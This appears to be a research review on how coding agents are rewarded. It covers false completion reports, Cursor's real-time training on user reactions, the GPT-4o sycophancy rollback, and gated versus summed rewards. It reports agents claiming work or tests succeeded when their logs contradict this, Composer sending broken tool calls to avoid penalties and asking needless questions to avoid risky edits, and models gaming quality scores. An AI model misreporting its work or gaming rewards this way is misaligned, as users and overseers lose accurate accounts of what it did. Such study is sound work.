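
A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. A note saying that `sorted(xs)[-2]` handles every list would count even if the agent didn't realize that duplicates were a problem. Several of the study's examples are similar. In one, an agent reported that its code filtered out certain sessions, and its tests passed, but under one condition the function returned before the filter could work. The 37% is therefore the rate of unreliable reports, and nobody knows how many of those reports the agent had reason to doubt when it wrote them.

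The evidence needed to catch the false claims was usually available, though. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the log of the work before it, and guidance on the common types of false claim. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. Finding errors in another agent's report is easier than finding them in one's own, so this doesn't show that the agents had recognized their errors. It does suggest that many could have corrected their reports by checking them against their own logs.

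In *AgentSWE*, a more controlled study, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five models build new AI agents from written requirements, add features to existing agents, or improve an agent's benchmark score. In 9 of the 61 final reports they checked (about 15%), the model claimed to have finished work when its own records contradicted this. These were 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on benchmark improvements. The rate is lower than in SWE-chat partly because this study counted only false claims of completion, not every unsupported statement.

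The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed success, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure. This suggests a bias towards good news, but any admission of partial failure was likely to be true. The new agents averaged only 11 out of 100 on hidden cases, so nearly all of them had failed at least partly. In 13 of the 33 runs in which a model delivered an edited agent, that agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted.

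Parikh compared each agent's final message with its command log to find reporting failures. An agent failed if it said that tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI failed in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most set-ups never failed. Claude Code never silently went along with a mistaken user, so an agent can apparently resist a user's false claim and still report its own work badly.

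People who can't read code are the least able to catch a misleading report. For *SWE-JOURNEY*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model play four kinds of user in long programming projects. They ran the tests for new features when the simulated user believed a stage of the work was complete. Averaged over 13 coding models, 78% of these tests passed when the user was a software architect, but only 20% when the user was a non-coder. Much of the gap probably arises because the non-coder's requests were vague about what to build, so it doesn't measure how often reports misled users.

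In the same study, Deng and colleagues used a language model to judge the open models' reasoning. It flagged about 16–17% of turns by the Qwen and DeepSeek models as cases where the model noticed a problem and dismissed it without good grounds. In these turns, the models often argued that no change was necessary and gave the user an overly optimistic conclusion. The rate for Hy3 was only 4%, although it completed less of the work than several models with higher rates. The judge model may have misread some of the reasoning, but a problem the agent noticed and dismissed is better evidence of a misleading report than a bug it never saw.

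### What could cause these behaviours

None of these studies compared the same model on coding tasks before and after preference training, so they can't show that preference training made agents more agreeable or their reports less accurate. The behaviours they measured probably have several causes.

Preference training is a plausible cause of this behaviour. Shapira and colleagues predict more agreement whenever the learned reward favours it, and OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o after adding a reward based on users' ratings. Lang and colleagues predict that reviewers who see only part of the work can end up rewarding hidden failures. But preference training doesn't have to have these effects, because raters who check the work can reward an agent for admitting a problem. In Parikh's conversations, newer models resisted pressure better than older ones, so agreement doesn't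 necessarily increase with each generation. The models also differed in size and training, so this trend can't be credited to better preference data.

Test rewards could contribute to false reports, because a score that depends only on whether the code passes does not penalise a false message. Hu and colleagues likewise did not score the content of the reasoning in their experiment, and it often concealed a cheat. The missing penalty explains why false reports might survive training, but not why they would tend to claim success. That tendency could come from imitation, since people usually summarise their changes after they have finished. It could also come from a judge model that rewards confident statements of completion. Yang and colleagues discuss the possibility that current rewards favour reports of completion over accurate ones, but they did not test it.

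Ordinary instruction-following explains much of the evidence on agreement. Developers want an agent to make the change they ask for, even when it would have chosen differently. This accounts for nearly all the behaviour in the refactoring study and much of the obedience to wrong diagnoses. It doesn't explain why an agent stays silent when the documentation contradicts an instruction, because the agent could follow the instruction and still point out the contradiction. Parikh's six replies, though few, therefore come closer to measuring deference than the thousands of refactoring turns do.

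Many of the inaccurate reports are probably plain errors. An agent that misunderstands its code will also describe it wrongly, whatever its training rewarded. But if error were the whole explanation, agents should sometimes report that working code is broken. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Error also doesn't explain well why an agent would claim that tests passed when, according to the log, none ran.

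Researchers could test this directly by taking differently trained copies of one model, like the three versions of Qwen in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, and asking each to report to the user on the same finished work. Each copy would receive the same log, which would plainly record an obstacle. Because the code would be identical, differences in programming skill would matter much less. If the copy trained on people's approval left out the obstacle more often than the original model, and the copy trained on test results did not, preference training would be the likely cause. If both trained copies left it out equally often, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as a reward that didn't depend on whether the report matched the log.

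## What happens when coding products train on users' reactions

People who use a coding product usually need the code they asked for to work, so their reactions may be a better guide to whether it does than those of paid raters, who will never use the code they judge. Two companies have published results from training on such reactions: Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, and Alibaba, whose Qwen Team used conversations with the company's own engineers. But a reward built from users' reactions is still a preference reward, and it can favour faulty code when users don't notice the fault before they react.

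### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Cursor started with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a weak signal from each one adds up. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

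$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. If both figures are relative changes and people were programming as much as before, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the benefit came from dropping suggestions that people would have rejected. That spares programmers a lot of distraction, but it doesn't mean the code they accept is more often correct. People accept or reject suggestions at a glance, so `sorted(xs)[-2]` would earn the full 0.75 reward if a user accepted it before thinking about duplicates.

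### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's agent, which edits files and runs commands. Its developers train it mainly on simulated tasks. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice, with extra rewards for style and communication. Users are much harder to simulate than computers, so Jackson, Trapani and colleagues added a second kind of training that uses real people, which they describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

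Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version on several evaluations, including CursorBench, a benchmark made from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the new version shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

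The speed matters because the training algorithm works best on reactions to the version of the model it is changing. Reactions to an older version may be about choices the current one no longer makes. Jackson and colleagues say that training on these older reactions would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

To find out whether the training improved Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Agents' edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't specify in the published results whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points, or how uncertain they are.

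Neither of the first two figures measures correctness. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two similar measures that Cursor uses to test the software around its models. One is the share of an agent's code that remains in the project after fixed periods. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied. It treats a pasted error report as a sign of dissatisfaction and a move to the next feature as a sign of satisfaction.

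These are sensible measures, but both can miss a bug. Until someone noticed a wrong answer, the faulty `second_largest` function would stay in a project and its user would be satisfied. A programmer might also delete working code because their plans changed. The shorter response times could account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction, since users may complain less about a faster agent even if its code is no better.

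The Tab figures illustrate another weakness of persistence as a measure. If an agent avoids difficult edits, a larger share of its edits will survive. The 2.28% rise would be more informative if reported with the number of edits each version made and the share of difficult tasks it attempted.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer did find ways to avoid difficult work. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began sending broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

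Suppose a satisfied user counts as +1 and a dissatisfied one as −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average. A discarded broken call has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Training can't reinforce discarded calls directly, but each penalised attempt makes valid calls on similar tasks less likely and therefore broken ones more likely. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, though the same pattern could develop in a model with no plan to avoid the penalty. They fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

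The other problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Users often do want a question when their request is ambiguous. Under the simplified Tab reward, the incentive to hold back disappears once the chance of success passes 25%. A quirk in Composer's reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't explain, kept the incentive from ever reversing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

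Users are probably annoyed when an agent sends broken commands or asks yet another question instead of fixing the bug, so neither behaviour is an attempt to please them. Composer exploited the rules that turned their reactions into numbers, much as other models exploit the program that runs their tests. Preference rewards can therefore lead to the kind of reward hacking usually associated with tests, even when users judge the work correctly.

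### Whether users are harder to fool than a benchmark

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, but argue that exploits are harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, whereas real users are "less forgiving". The researchers suggest that each hack becomes a bug report that helps the company fix the reward.

Training on real users' reactions has some advantages over training on benchmarks. Users have a reason to complain when their program is broken. Real use also removes a cue that can encourage cheating. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said that models can sometimes tell when they are in a fake environment and try tricks there to raise their reward.

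But the argument works only for hacks that users notice and dislike. A convincing error draws no complaint, stays in the codebase and earns a good reward. Jackson and colleagues say that optimizing the reward produces a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that condition is in dispute. Their own examples don't clearly support the argument either. They caught the excess of questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and they don't say that user complaints led to either discovery.

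How much users notice depends on how closely they look, and evidence from code review suggests that AI-assisted code often gets little scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure for changes without detectable AI use was 46%, so attention had fallen for both groups. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review.

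These figures probably understate how much checking happens, because a programmer may test an agent's work before opening a pull request. They also concern a reviewer's response, while Cursor's reward comes from the user. Still, a company can't assume that someone examined code just because it was kept.

Cursor's final evaluations offer some protection, because the company would not release a version that scored noticeably worse on CursorBench, however much users liked it. But with up to five releases aday, declines too small to detect in any one version could add up, unless the company also compares new versions with much older ones.

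### What professional developers' complaints taught a model

The strongest evidence that users' reactions can improve correctness comes from *The Verification Horizon*. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations in which senior software engineers at its company used a coding assistant for their daily work, such as fixing bugs, adding features and reorganising code. Half the conversations ended within three rounds, where a round is a user's message and the assistant's full response.

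A language model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each of the engineer's replies as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to the assistant's previous work. It was instructed to cite words from the message as evidence and to label unclear cases neutral. Excluding opening requests, which came before there was any work to react to, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

The complaints were mostly about whether the work was right.

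| Reason for the complaint | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution | 56.6% | The program stopped because a module was missing |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant changed a button in a list instead of the one in a popup |
| Omission | 8.9% | The assistant ignored a required time window |
| Unrequested changes | 6.3% | The user wanted the previous colours back |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% | The work was slow or roundabout |
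| Communication | 2.1% | The answer was unclear or badly formatted |

Nvidia's paid raters mentioned clarity or relevance in more than half of their reasons, while the engineers rarely complained about communication. The two sets of categories differ, and people asked to compare two answers will naturally mention more than people who are annoyed by one. But the contrast fits the engineers' situation, since many of them had just run the program and some just pasted in the error message.

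Positive reactions were less informative. In several of the published examples, the engineer wrote something like "do it" to approve a plan before the assistant had written the code. A persuasive but mistaken plan could earn the same response. However, positive reactions made up only a small part of the data.

The labelling model also recorded whether each reaction was fair. If a user objects when the assistant has correctly followed an instruction, training on that reaction would teach the assistant to avoid correct behaviour. The model labelled 98.9% of users' evaluations reasonable and about 0.8% of the negative ones unfair.

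This separation is a good idea, because an unfair complaint about a correct disagreement is the sort of feedback that could teach sycophancy. The 98.9% figure deserves less confidence, because the labelling model read a shortened conversation, without the assistant's reasoning or most of its tool output, and didn't run the code. It may have tended to accept the user's account. It also couldn't identify the opposite mistake, in which a user was satisfied with code that didn't work.

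#### Training on spans of a conversation

The Qwen Team trained its model directly on the labeled conversations with Span-KTO, a variant of the KTO algorithm that needs only a good or bad label for each span. A span is a continuous stretch of the assistant's output with the same label, normally its response to one request. The team chose not to train a reward model on the labels because it would reduce very diverse wishes to one fixed score, and the team expected a stronger coding model to exploit the difference between that score and what users wanted.

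For a span $S$, the implicit reward is

$$r(S) = \log \frac{\pi(S \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is everything that came before the span, $\pi(S \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes the span, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(S \mid x)$ is the same probability for its frozen starting version. The value is positive if training has made the span more likely and negative if it has made the span less likely. Span-KTO compares it with $z$, a running average over recent spans, and computes a loss, which training tries to lower:

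$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_{+}\,\sigma\big(\gamma\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the user approved,} \\ -\lambda_{-}\,\sigma\big(-\gamma\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the user objected.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ sets how quickly it does so, and the two $\lambda$s set the weight of approvals and objections. Training makes approved spans more likely and rejected spans less likely, but the effect weakens as the model moves in that direction. With $\lambda_{-} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the settings that worked best, a rejected span has a loss of −0.50 when $r(S)$ is at the running average, −0.73 when it is 100 below, and −0.99 when it is 500 below, where lowering it further barely reduces the loss.

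Neutral spans don't enter this formula, and the model learns to imitate them as in ordinary fine-tuning. If an engineer tries `second_largest` on `[5, 5, 3]` and complains, training pushes the model away from the buggy response. If the engineer never tries a list with duplicates and asks for something else, the reaction will probably count as neutral, and the model will learn to copy the bug. Neutral reactions were by far the most common, so this method depends heavily on the responses that received them being good.

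#### The effect on benchmark scores

The team compared Span-KTO with plain imitation of the same conversations. Span-KTO scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for imitation. It scored 7.8 points higher than imitation on SWE-bench Multilingual, and 28.1% compared with 14.8% on Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark. Span-KTO also did best on the other two benchmarks the team tried.

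This is good evidence against the idea that preference rewards always trade correctness for approval. The training used people's reactions, but the SWE-bench scores came from tests that were not used in training. Both versions were trained on the same conversations, so most of the difference must come from the engineers' approvals and rejections of responses and how Span-KTO used them.

A simpler approach still trained the model to imitate responses but gave less weight to rejected ones. Reducing their weight to 0.8 raised the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and ignoring them lowered it to 37.2%. A response that an engineer rejects may contain fifty sensible steps and one mistake, so discarding it loses a lot of useful training material.

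The baseline in this comparison was trained by imitation, not by reinforcement learning from tests, so the gains don't show whether the model would have learned more from tests. The published scores for these models also don't separate fixes the models wrote themselves from fixes they copied. The team had found with its behaviour monitor that copying was common in another model.

The experiment was also safer than Cursor's loop because the Qwen Team trained on a fixed set of past conversations. The new model couldn't be rewarded for giving a response whose error an engineer missed, whereas Cursor's model can be, several times a day. The Qwen result shows that professional developers' reactions contain useful information about correctness, but not how reliable that information would remain if a model trained against the same developers for months. No one measured whether the remaining errors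 had become harder for people to spot.

The team also had a judge model score both versions' work on SWE-bench Verified in six categories. On unsolved tasks, Span-KTO's scores were 34.5% higher than the baseline's for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication, which included explaining problems to the user more clearly. On solved tasks, no category improved by more than 6.8%. Training on engineers' complaints may therefore have made the model's failures easier to recognise, rather than teaching it to hide them. The evidence is suggestive, since another model did the scoring and the two versions failed on somewhat different tasks.

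### The GPT-4o rollback

Outside coding, OpenAI tried to use more feedback from users in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considered these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But it believed that the new rewards and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

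OpenAI's explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' theory well, but it is the company's early diagnosis, and the release also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy for release decisions. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. Cursor's published evidence for its real-time training is also an A/B test of users' reactions. Composer's users could run its code, which makes their reactions more trustworthy, but an A/B test that relies on the same kinds of reaction as the reward will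 miss the same problems that the reward misses.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a release even when A/B results look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### When output doubles and reverts don't

Companies can observe longer-term signals in software projects too, such as whether a change merges, whether someone later reverts it, and how soon a bug fix follows. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked these signals for 802 developers at a software company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. Nobody trained a model on the results, but they suggest what a reward based on these signals would contain.

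| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes, but the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. That is reassuring, because developers should have had to revert more work if a lot of the code were seriously broken. It also counts against the simplest version of the worry about pleasing reviewers, which is that AI-written changes look good enough to merge but soon fail.

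The result is weaker evidence about less obvious bugs, because developers revert a change when it causes enough trouble to justify removing all of it. If they found the duplicate bug, they would fix it with a one-word edit rather than revert the change. He and colleagues estimate that with the AI use reached by April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In a separate check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but it couldn't link a fix to the lines that had caused the problem. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly and that slower damage remains possible.

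Merging would have become a less informative reward over the course of the study. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and around half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI reviewers approve some changes automatically, so a model trained on merges there would partly be learning to produce code that AI reviewers approve.

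Reviewers did examine the AI-written code. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The problem was that reviewers had too little time, which better judgement can't fix.

### What makes a reaction informative

The Qwen engineers were experts who could run what they received and had to make it work. ChatGPT's users were members of the public who often clicked a button right after reading a reply. No study has varied these conditions one at a time for a coding model, so their relative importance is uncertain, but other experiments give some guidance.

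Whether users see the result before reacting probably matters most. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant misled people far less when its simulated customers found out what they had bought before judging it. With code, users can often see the result within seconds, which is unusually easy, but running a program reveals only the faults that the chosen input triggers. A pasted error message is therefore much stronger evidence that code is wrong than silence is that it is right. Cursor treats a user's moving on to the next task as a strong sign of success, which seems too generous unless the user has at least run the code.

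Expertise helps people choose test inputs that expose errors and recognise a wrong answer. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment could run their programs, but they still rated an agreeable chatbot about as highly as one that helped them far more.

Reactions should come from the person who has to deal with the consequences of a mistake. A developer who needs a feature tomorrow has good reason to test it, but one with a target for merged pull requests has less, particularly if someone else will maintain the code. In *On Autopilot?*, AI-assisted changes from contributors with little ownership of a project got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. Users who are dissatisfied enough to leave may also be missing from the data, because they send no complaints.

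Waiting longer gives faults time to appear, but it makes training harder. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, which suits a five-hour cycle. If Cursor waited a week to see whether the code survived, the reward would be for edits made by a model about 34 versions old. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, so that users will respond less often but judge a complete result. Even then, Cursor notes in its account of Composer 2.5 that it gets harder to work out which of an agent's many decisions earned a reward when one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A bug report a month later might identify the exact line that failed, but the company could use it to improve the model only if it had recorded which conversation produced that line.

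## Comparing and combining preference and test rewards

Researchers have come close several times to comparing two copies of the same coding model, one trained on people's choices and the other on test results. But each time, either the people weren't judging code, or they were replaced by a model or formula. Some of these experiments are more useful for learning how to combine the two rewards than for deciding which is better.

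### Copies of one model under different rewards

Bai and colleagues applied RLHF from ordinary conversation to models fine-tuned on Python. Afterwards, the smaller models solved fewer HumanEval problems and the larger ones solved more. The researchers tested the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, under ten combinations of sampling settings before and after RLHF, taking the best result each time. The RLHF version did better whether it had one attempt at each problem or a hundred.

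The gain was modest, and putting a couple of coding examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better. The researchers presumed that RLHF had made the models better at following instructions in general. Their preference data contained hardly any code, and most of the workers probably couldn't have judged it, so the experiment can't show the effect of preferences about programs. Bai and colleagues also warned that human feedback no longer properly penalises a model's errors once they are subtle enough.

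*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) compares a learned reward with raw results from the compiler and tests. DeepSeek's researchers worried that problems with few tests would give noisy pass-or-fail scores, so they trained a reward model on those results, not on people's opinions, and used its scores instead. On two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, the learned reward clearly beat the raw results. The reward model may have applied what it learned from well-tested problems to poorly tested ones. The following year, DeepSeek stopped using learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models exploited them. Both decisions could be right, since a learned score can be more accurate than a small test suite at first and easier to exploit later.

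A reward model's training data also matters. *CodeScaler* (2026) compares three reward models, one general-purpose and two for code, with a pass-or-fail test reward on the same 24,000 problems. Only CodeScaler itself, trained on preference pairs from verified coding problems, did better than the tests. On two other datasets, it beat them by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The general-purpose model is the closest of the three to an ordinary preference reward, so its failure to beat the tests is some evidence in favour of tests, although it was not specialised in code.

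The training algorithm can cause problems even when every preference is accurate. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares imitating good answers with DPO, which learns from preference pairs. One example in the paper has three possible answers, which could be three versions of `second_largest`. The only training pair prefers the correct version to one that crashes.

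| Program | Before training | A perfect DPO solution | Perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| A version that crashes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 50% | 80% | 0% |

DPO's loss depends only on the two programs in the pair. It reaches zero once the model stops writing the crashing version, even if the correct version has also become rarer and the model now mostly writes the version with the duplicate bug. In real training runs on small models, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, and raised the probability of the outputs the model was already most likely to produce.

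Yin and colleagues then tested six goals using problems from APPS. Imitation was enough for correctness, security and avoiding common signs of bad design, where the model can copy a good answer. Adding DPO after imitation helped with speed, complexity and conciseness, where the best known answer may not be the best possible one. Despite the paper's title, a program can measure most of these goals, so the study compares training methods more than it tests human judgement.

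The broadest comparison of rewards is *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, by Ouyang (not the one at OpenAI), Qian and colleagues (2026). They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard problems, using GRPO and one of five automatic rewards. The rewards were for correct format, valid syntax, passing static checks (which analyse code without running it), similarity to a reference solution, and passing tests. Two of the models write from left to right as usual. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several passes.

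The table averages the published scores on HumanEval, MBPP, their extended versions and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Before | Format | Syntax | Static checks | Similarity | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1 | 70.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 72.6 |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9 | 52.3 | 45.0 | 55.5 | 53.2 | 52.2 |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 61.4 | 57.3 | 59.4 |

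Tests worked best for Qwen2.5-Coder and static checks for the other three models, though Seed-Coder's margin is too small to be meaningful. Static checks also saved time, because running tests nearly doubled the training time of the two ordinary models. Their success is surprising, since a static checker would find nothing wrong with `sorted(xs)[-2]`. But few attempts at hard problems pass any test suite, so a model may learn more from a reward it receives often.

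Combining two reasonable rewards can hurt a model more than using either alone. DiffuCoder solved 65.2% of HumanEval before training, 62.2% after training on format alone and 59.1% after training on tests alone. With both rewards together, it solved 47.6%. Introducing the rewards in stages, from format to syntax to static checks to tests, brought the best result back to 64.6%. None of the five rewards came from people's preferences, so the study can't show whether tests are a better reward than reviewers' judgments.

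### Adding a quality score, or making it conditional

Tests ignore whether code is readable or does more than the user asked, so a developer may want to reward quality as well. The simplest method is a weighted sum. Let $c$ be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, let $q$ be a quality score between 0 and 1 from people or a reward model, and let $w$ be the weight on correctness:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = w\,c + (1-w)\,q.$$

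Suppose a developer sets $w = 0.3$. A polished program that fails its tests, with a quality score of 0.9, gets a reward of $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$. A plain program that passes, with a quality score of 0.3, gets $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$, so training favours the failing one.

In general, the wrong program wins when $(1-w)\,q_{\text{wrong}} > w + (1-w)\,q_{\text{right}}$, which rearranges to

$$q_{\text{wrong}} - q_{\text{right}} > \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

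With $w = 0.3$, a quality gap above 0.43 is enough to rank the failing program first, and the gap here is 0.6. Raising $w$ above 0.375 puts the correct program ahead. Because the gap can't exceed 1, any $w$ above 0.5 guarantees that a passing program beats a failing one.

A gate gives the quality score only to programs that pass:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = c\,\big(w + (1-w)\,q\big).$$

The polished wrong program now earns 0 whatever the weights, while the plain correct one still earns 0.51 at $w = 0.3$.

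A large $w$ may look just as safe as a gate, but it isn't when a model trains with GRPO. Suppose every attempt at a hard problem fails. Under the sum, each attempt earns $(1-w)\,q$, and the factor $(1-w)$ cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards, which leaves

$$\frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q},$$

where $\bar q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the quality scores. If two failed programs have quality 0.9 and two have 0.3, the adjustments are +1, +1, −1 and −1, even if quality has only 1% of the weight. On problems the model can't solve, a weighted sum therefore trains it purely on quality. A gate gives all four attempts 0, so the model learns nothing from them, which is usually preferable to learning to polish wrong code.

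In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the two designs on the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Their quality score rated the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. To train the reward model that produced this score, they had a larger model write a line of reasoning, improve it, and then worsen it with factual errors or gaps in logic. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model to prefer the better versions.

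When the researchers added the reasoning score to the test reward, the score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps, while performance on LiveCodeBench stalled. With a gate, the score rose slowly and performance improved steadily. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, produced results between the two. Each run lasted only 500 steps, but all used the same model and reward model, so the differences are very likely due to how the rewards were combined.

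The reward model picked the better reasoning only 62.6% of the time on 219 pairs that the researchers had checked by hand, compared with 50% for guessing. Its gated reasoning score still improved training. Across nine benchmark scores, the coding model averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training on format and tests alone, and 58.5% when that score was added.

Two other teams report the same pattern on different tasks. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model trained to write tests that expose bugs. The model exploited a score for its intermediate steps until the researchers awarded that score only when the whole attempt succeeded. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes an agent that raised its reward by getting worse at its task. Making the rewards for good behaviour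 depend on correct answers stopped this. That agent's main score measured partial overlap with the right answer, not whether code passed tests.

Despite these results, sums with fixed weights remain common. Rewards that adjust their weights are still at an early stage, according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026). One reward it describes counts preferences only after the code runs successfully.

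A gate can also use an auditing model instead of tests. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward for answers that such a model flags as suspicious. Among answers with very high scores, the original reward could barely separate genuine ones from exploits. After the reduction, genuine answers kept 78–82% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%. A moderate reduction cut both sycophancy and cheating on code, but too strong a reduction suppressed genuine answers. Like the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, the method depends on how accurate its detector is.

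### When the gate opens for wrong code

A gate relies on the tests to decide which programs are correct. Two correct versions of `second_largest` and two with the duplicate bug all pass the two simple tests, so the test reward alone doesn't change the model. Suppose a gated quality bonus scores the buggy versions 0.9 because they come with confident explanations, and the correct ones 0.3 because they come with none. The same cancellation as before then gives the buggy programs +1 each and the correct ones −1, so the bonus trains the model towards the bug, however small the bonus is.

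A developer could weaken this effect by not dividing by the standard deviation, which would keep the influence of a small bonus small. Better tests would remove the cause. The bonus can also help if the quality it rewards goes along with correctness. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model trained only on format and tests wrote a perfect-square checker that overlooked negative numbers, so it passed the ordinary tests but failed the extended ones. The reasoning of the model trained with the gated reasoning score covered negative inputs from the start. On HumanEval's extended tests, the test-only reward lowered the success rate from 84.1% to 81.1%, while the gated version raised it to 86.0%. A gated bonus for careful reasoning can therefore make up for gaps in the tests, but a gated bonus for confident presentation may make the problem worse.

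*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving code quality, found that optimising a single automatic quality score encourages cheating. Some models, for example, learned to write trivial code. Methods that repeatedly revised code to satisfy a static analyser preserved correctness mainly when they also required the code to pass tests.

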